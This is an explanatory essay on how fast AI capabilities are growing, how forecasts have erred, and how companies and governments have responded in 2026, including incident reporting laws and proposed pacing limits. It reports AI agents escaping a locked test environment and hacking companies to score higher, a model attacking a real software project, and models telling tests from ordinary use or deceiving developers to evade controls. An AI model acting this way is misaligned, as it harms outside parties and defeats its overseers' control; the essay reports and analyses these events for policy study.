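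Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Two indices that combine many tests of ability show no break like the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could get much better at predicting one token without improving as much at writing the thousands it uses to work through a problem.

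### The case for a levelling curve

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that the curve had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

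Comparing the two curves' errors is not a fair test, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise squared error in the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Squaring the errors without taking logarithms gives the newest models nearly all the weight, because a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a 20% miss on a two-minute one. METR had rejected the logistic curve partly because early data are a poor guide to where growth will level off, as with epidemics.

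The prediction is easy to check. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. The fitted curve is steepest in mid-2025, when the best horizons were between an hour and a half and two hours, so it should level off at roughly three to four hours.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
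| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week |

Growth continued past the ceiling, and even the low end of the range for Opus 4.6 is above it. METR had published its result for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the most recent of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used was released on 19 November.

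Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training to reason step by step, each following its own logistic curve:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

In this fit, basic ability grew fastest in November 2024, and reasoning was due to grow fastest in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves, starting one after another, keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A smooth exponential trend can therefore come from a series of breakthroughs that each run out, and it ends with little warning if no new breakthrough arrives.

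OpenAI's loss data partly support this. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. But pretraining improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the data as evidence that gains from pretraining had not run out.

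The two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts up to about July 2026, when the two-part forecast began to level off. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no levelling off, though there are only a few months of data with which to distinguish the two models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already tested several curves on data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. For now, ability is growing at least exponentially on METR's scale. Ge and colleagues were still right that a curve's fit to past data cannot guarantee the next breakthrough.

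### Why AI harm has no case count

Each case of an infectious disease can cause more cases and is also a small amount of the harm that officials fear. No AI statistic measures something with both properties. The closest parallel would be a program that copies itself from computer to computer, with every copy making more. An increase in the length of tasks that AI models can complete does not cause further increases in that way, and a model that fails at a task has not injured anyone.

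The obvious substitute is a count of incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. If people use AI N times in a year, a share p of those uses does harm and somebody reports a share r of the harmful events, the number of reported incidents is

N · p · r

Suppose that in one year use triples, safeguards halve the chance of harm per use, and a new law doubles the share of incidents that companies report. Reported incidents would triple, even though harmful events rose by only half and each use became safer. If reporters instead tire of routine chatbot failures and cover fewer of them, incidents could seem to grow more slowly than they do, as British infections did in March 2020 because tests were scarce. A simple count also gives a wrong answer in a customer-service chat the same weight as an attack on a hospital.

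Even a perfect count of harms so far would give no warning of some dangers. Suppose a kind of cyberattack takes a skilled person 40 hours, and no model can yet do it. As the length of the tasks that models can complete rises from 5 hours to 10 and then 20, the number of such attacks by AI stays at zero, but after one more doubling models can carry them out. Institutions can't calculate an overtaking time here because there are no small early harms to base it on, so they have to track what models can do instead. The drawback is that models can reach such a threshold without anybody using them to do harm.

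### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI would behave more like an epidemic if better models produced still better models sooner. Suppose each doubling of ability makes AI research s times as fast, but the next doubling takes d times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before.

If the latest doubling took 4 months, s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, the next doublings take 3.2 months, then 2.6, and so on. All the doublings together, including the 4-month one, would take no more than 20 months, so ability would rise faster and faster until it met some other limit. If the two values are swapped, the next doublings take 5, 6.3 and 7.8 months, and growth fades. A small difference in the ratio of s to d can decide between these outcomes when the ratio is close to 1, as it can with the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic.

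The best evidence for strong feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

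Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause of the acceleration. In July, METR (2026) cited sources in which researchers estimated that AI speeds up their work about twofold to fourfold, but it warned that these estimates should be treated with great caution.

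The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index of ability roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and then held steady. Anthropic's rate did the same in late 2025. Nobody credits the first speed-up to AIs doing research, because the models of 2024 were not good enough. The second could be the same technique arriving later at another company. Feedback should make progress speed up repeatedly, but each company has sped up only once so far. A single step of this size is compatible with d/s above or below 1.

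Even weak feedback would matter to institutions. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI research by AI would probably speed up dangerous abilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation within companies or society's capacity to respond. If a law takes two years to pass, the time horizon doubles between three and four times in that period at the old rate, and nearly seven times at the new one.

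### What could slow the harm

Models do much worse at ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while most jobs involve other people, unstated background and results that are hard to judge. According to one of METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the code changes that pass a standard automated test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's November release, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

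*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A gap of 33 times is about five doublings. If models improved at real work as fast as they do on the benchmark, their performance on real work would be about 18 months behind. Naam says that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would make the delay longer. But his comparison depends on the mix of tasks. If a fifth of the jobs that employees gave the models were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them at any task length. Average reliability can also hide extraordinary results. In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most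 famous in mathematics.

An AI's unreliability protects people less from deliberate misuse than from a badly run office, because an attacker can try again. At a 50% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. In practice, attempts at the same task aren't independent. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and succeeded sometimes on the rest. An attacker with unlimited retries would therefore complete about two-thirds of these tasks.

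Physical and organisational limits slow some AI harms more than others. A person who wants to release a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and some practical skill, however good the instructions are. Mass unemployment or dependence on faulty systems would also take time to develop, because companies need months or years to reorganise their work around a new model. Officials therefore have good reason to expect AI's use to lag behind its abilities for some risks, but little reason to expect this for cyberattacks, because malicious software needs neither a laboratory nor a reorganisation.

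### Forecasts that were too low, and too high

In forecasting contests, people have often underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 13% of competition mathematics problems in one benchmark, and it solved 50%. On a broad multiple-choice exam they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. But they were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with outstanding records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

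These errors are large, but it is not clear that exponential growth bias caused them. A test score cannot grow past 100%, and winning a medal is a single event with no growth rate. The forecasters may have misjudged which problems were hard for AI without misjudging any growth rate.

Cotra's record tells us more because she worked explicitly with doubling times. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend would have brought it to a little under 20 hours by December. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. In November, Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours. Her first forecast was therefore probably too low and her second too high,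 although METR had changed the tasks in between.

Cotra understood that growth was exponential but chose too slow a rate, which is a different mistake from picturing growth as a straight line. Going from 5 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and going from 5 to 40 takes three. The specialists who overestimated COVID-19's doubling time made a similar mistake.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that by that August models would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform*, a thread that tdo began in 2025, noted that the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so progress had been half as fast as forecast. The scenario also predicted that the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025, but in August GPT-5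 managed only 25 minutes. Yet Mowshowitz says that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months ahead of the same scenario. Because the scenario erred in both directions, its errors look more like ordinary uncertainty than a consistent bias.

Longer-range forecasts are further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

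Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the late dates. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028. Someone who foresaw only half the doublings, a typical error in laboratory experiments, would expect this in 2030. Even someone who expected linear growth, of 40 hours every 3.6 months, would put it in 2041. The panel's milestone is harder than a year-long software task, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. People who answer 2050 must doubt either that the trend will last or that it measures what most jobs require, and models' poor results on real work give them some reason to.

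Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports surveys from August in which 91% of responding staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if people who believe in rapid progress go to work for AI companies, see unreleased models there and own shares whose value depends on those models. A yes-or-no question about 2030 cannot separate these explanations, because it does not measure how fast respondents think AI is improving.

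## How institutions have responded to AI warning signs

Institutions have had to respond to AI while experts disagree about how fast its dangers are growing and whether some of them exist. As in January 2020, part of the dispute is about priorities. AI already causes harm that courts can examine, and many people think governments should deal with that harm first.

### Present harms and extreme risks

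Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

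People who put present harms first can point to identifiable victims here, a product that its maker can change, and officials who already have the power to sue. A disaster caused by an AI beyond human control has no victims yet and may never have any. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors contrasted such talk with discussion of "actual risks", which rather assumes that the future risk isn't real, though a risk can be real before it has hurt anybody. But their position is harder to refute than the influenza comparison, because the new virus was visibly multiplying in January 2020 and AI harm has no equivalent of a case count.

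The editors' complaint also implies that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

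Reading about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment it raised them by 0.18. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough to produce three or four false positives by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

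Reading alarming headlines doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, at least right afterward. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened, which suggests that a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare a biased hiring tool with human extinction.

People giving these ratings can worry about every risk at once, but an agency with 50 investigators has to choose which ones to pursue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. The lawsuits are slight evidence against this, because the states filed most of them two weeks after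 the White House signed an agreement about superintelligence. But state lawyers and the White House have separate staff, so neither had to drop other work to act.

The two concerns may also help each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other threats to humanity worse. For example, a government will find it harder to organise a quarantine if chatbots have widely spread false medical advice. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says one should generally assume that claims of competition between the two are false. That is too strong for budgets, but outside audits and incident reports would help against both kinds of harm.

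Emphasizing present harms may also win more public support for regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. They list exponential growth bias among the reasons extinction warnings fail to move people. But a law written to protect children from chatbots may do nothing about a dangerous model that a company has not released.

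### From the July incidents to the midterms

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, later reported that an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July.

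A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, and senior executives signed too (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

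| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked other companies |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter |
| September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 29 September | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
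| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 19 November | Trump says "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |
| 22 and 30 November | OpenAI proposes shared limits on AI development |

The Associated Press reported the first of Trump's remarks, Reuters the second and Bloomberg the third. The remarks do not move steadily towards either concern or dismissal, and the "hoax" remark and the accord were only 15 days apart.

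The accord came nine weeks after the letter, which is quick for a government, but it mostly covers what companies do internally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Also in September, the administration agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which came closer to the letter's international request.

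Congress has been slower. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The new Congress will meet more than five months after the letter. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 2.7-fold in that period.

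### Why the response has been slow

Some of the delay happens because people misjudge how fast AI is advancing, even when they follow the technology professionally. In July, OpenAI said in a statement that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Four months later it was proposing limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the speed of progress since roughly the summer had helped change his mind.

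These people may have expected exponential growth to continue at the old rate, doubling every seven months, but they were not expecting linear growth. The old rate would have produced about a 1.5-fold rise in four months, while the new rate produced a nearly 2.2-fold rise. An error of that size could delay a company's response by a few months, but not much more. Trump's "hoax" remark was a denial that the danger exists, not an error about growth rates.

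An explanation based on incentives fits more of the record. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, although all would do better by cooperating. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company then gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, so a company that wants to slow down has a good reason to ask for a law that imposes one.

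The companies do have some room to slow down, though. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November. Amodei argues that a company can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, because good job candidates and customers prefer companies that do. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and a longer delay would test his argument better.

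Competition with China is harder to classify. Trump accepts guardrails only if they don't leave the United States far behind. Amodei wants much stricter rules but also opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Competition gives a company that would lose sales an incentive to underreact, but an official who sincerely thinks a Chinese lead would be the greater danger is weighing two risks, and acting on that judgement is not necessarily underreaction. An offer of a joint slowdown that both countries could verify would help to distinguish these motives, because someone who worried only about falling behind should welcome it.

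Other disagreements are clearly about substance. Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely with enough care, while some people at AI companies want training to stop. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and so has a commercial interest in the answer, has spent the year opposing Amodei on China and on openly available models. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's latest proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which matters for how the rules are designed but doesn't show that the danger is small.

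### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose warning signs for AI in advance. They suggested asking experts which advances would have to come before a harmful or transformative one, and mapping how those advances depend on each other. An advance that many others depend on is a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. When researchers reach it, governments and the public should reconsider their plans while they still have time.

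This approach suits harms that have no early cases to count. In the earlier example of a 40-hour cyberattack, a canary such as success at 10-hour attacks would give warning two doublings of task length in advance. The map can still be wrong, because a model may acquire a dangerous ability without passing through the stages experts expected.

AI companies have since adopted thresholds of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for it, a company can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, give half of the novices access to a model, and compare how many in each group succeed.

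A threshold like this can trigger action before anyone dies, which makes it better than most of the triggers that governments used in 2020. But it works only if the tests are good. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that the evaluations on which such commitments depend are not on track to play the role people expect. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a reassuring result may not reflect how they behave outside tests.

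AI companies set their own risk thresholds, run the tests and decide how to respond to the results, even though they would lose money by stopping development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone might achieve little, but it means the least careful developer can lead all the others to weaken their thresholds.

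### What companies have to report

California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges the developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
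- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the fourth can occur before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's agents hacked two companies in July, but nothing suggests the agents injured anybody, so any duty to report the incident would have depended on whether they had deceived OpenAI and how dangerous the deception was. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway.

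The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is better suited to early warning. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or rights. Signing is optional, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

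These deadlines are all short compared with the months it takes for AI's abilities to double, but they would be dangerously long for a program that copied itself between computers. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 32 after five days and almost 33,000 after 15.

Another problem with SB 53 is that it defines a large model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that were the most capable of their time. If he was counting every kind of training that the law counts, an incident involving one of those models might not be reportable. Computing power was a sensible stand-in for ability when legislators chose the threshold, but better training methods have since weakened the link. A California agency must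 recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

The law protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger, so a warning does not have to wait for management's approval. This strength was rare in the earlier successes.

### Outside testing and a compulsory wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation that would go much further. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and allow outside testing, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company that trained a model much stronger than its predecessors would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

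The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model with the help of its current one, but would need only 80 with the help of a stronger model it has just finished. During the wait, the company continues at the 120-day pace.

| Wait before using the stronger model | Days to build the next one |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
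| 14 days | 85 |
| 60 days | 100 |
| 90 days | 110 |

In this example, a 60-day wait removes half of the acceleration, and a 90-day wait removes three-quarters. The wait matters more when the feedback is stronger. If the new model could cut the work to 30 days, a 60-day wait would raise that to 75. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, which would slow the work in the first example by only five days.

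Waiting also gives evaluators time to find problems, but this helps only if they can see the evidence they need. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October assessment, though METR kept the right to say so and to state whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material. A legislator still could not check those conclusions. A law could require companies to show the full evidence to a government agency in confidence, which would let the agency check it while protecting the companies' secrets from competitors.

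Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three figures. They would show how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures would make changes in pace easier to notice, as weekly death counts did in 2020. Unlike those counts, they would come from the companies they describe, so the embedded evaluators would have to verify them.

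### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a loss of 0.90 has a perplexity of about 2.5, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that a model writes out.

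Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not know what those abilities will be. At the recent rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured, loss would fall by 0.02, the width of that range, in less than seven weeks.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in broader terms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

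One advantage of using a perplexity limit as a trigger is that a company can measure perplexity early, before it has taught the model to do useful work and before anyone is hurt. A numerical limit is also harder to dispute than a general promise to build safely. The objections are that the number leaves out relevant information and that a company could easily manipulate it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

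| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss because most of the difference between them comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, so a model whose loss stays above the limit may still be capable.

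A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models learn by reward and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also complains that a company could make its loss look worse while keeping its model almost as useful. Suppose it trained a model always to reserve 5% of its probability for a symbol that never appears. Each correct token would then get 95% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. That is four months of progress at the recent rate, although the model would be just as useful to anyone who ignored the symbol. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting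 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

Auditors would easily spot such crude tricks. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900 and the passage has 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If another company's model has the same total loss but divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.72. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. Dividing by the number of characters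 instead would fix this if everyone used the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble a shared test fairly easily.

Researchers would also keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. The unused methods would accumulate, and AI ability could jump if the limit ended or somebody stole them. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit because the time gained is valuable and because improving a flawed standard is easier than starting without one. They would prefer a limit that also restrained research into pretraining methods, and they note that Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had complied.

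Kaplan is also open to shared limits. He would add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to agree on, as METR's uncertainty about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration suggests.

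### Who can order action

The proposals matter partly because existing powers leave a large gap.

| Who can act | Trigger | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Its own threshold, which it can change | Delay or stop training or release |
| California's attorney general | A developer breaks a duty under SB 53 | Seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| The European Commission | A serious concern about a model on the EU market | Require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model |
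| The US federal government | None fixed in advance | Ask companies to keep their voluntary promises |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026, are the strongest in the table. But they concern models that companies offer in the European Union, so they would be of little use against an American company that kept a model to itself and used it to build a stronger one. That is the case that most worries Amodei and Pachocki. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of such internal use, but it does not let the state stop that use.

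A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. One with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets aside money for responding to an incident, so an agency would have to pay for staff and computers from its existing budget or rely on the company's. New Zealand's farmers and government, by contrast, agree in advance on how to pay for responding to a pest.

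In an emergency, a president might find a usable power in an older law, as California did when it treated an invasive seaweed as an oil spill. Officials would then have to argue, during the incident, about whether the power applied. The seaweed grew slowly enough to leave time for that, but an AI agent loose on the internet might spread too fast. If the agent were running on computers abroad, the US government could use the new hotline to warn the Chinese government, but neither could order the other to switch it off.
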